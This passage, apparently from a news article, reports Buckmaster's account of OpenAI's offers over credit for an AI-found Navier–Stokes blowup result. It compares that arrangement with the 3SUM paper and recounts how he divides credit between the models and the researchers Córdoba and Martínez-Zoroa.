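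OpenAI representatives made Buckmaster two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post the Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He reports that one representative twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers. He says that when he told them he would go public if OpenAI released the result as proposed, he was asked why he would ruin his career.

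OpenAI's replies, as Buckmaster reports them, also give an account more favourable to the company. It contacted the mathematicians before publishing, said it wanted to avoid competing with them, and offered computing resources. It was willing to let the Euler result appear first and to say publicly that the two deserved the prize. The smooth-force version of the problem is part of the official prize statement, so a team could have chosen it without seeing anyone's drafts. Buckmaster accuses nobody of taking his data. He had not seen OpenAI's proof and says he does not know how the model found it.

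The second offer resembles the arrangement for the 3SUM paper, in which outside experts write up a company's proof and credit the model. Such an arrangement can be unfair to an expert who is still trying to solve the problem, even if it is reasonable for one who isn't. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had no current project that the proof overtook, and they had not worked on their earlier attempts since 2023. Buckmaster would have been writing up, without his collaborator, a rival's solution to a problem he was still working on.

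The two cases also differ in how much time the mathematicians had. The confidentiality agreement gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams several weeks to make their paper readable. Buckmaster says outside pressure forced him and Alpöge to publish early, and he apologized for the Euler paper, calling it "AI slop".

Buckmaster divides the credit more precisely than Vassilevska Williams does. He says that the models did much of the work on the proofs but that the ideas behind the approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with rougher forces. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for that work.
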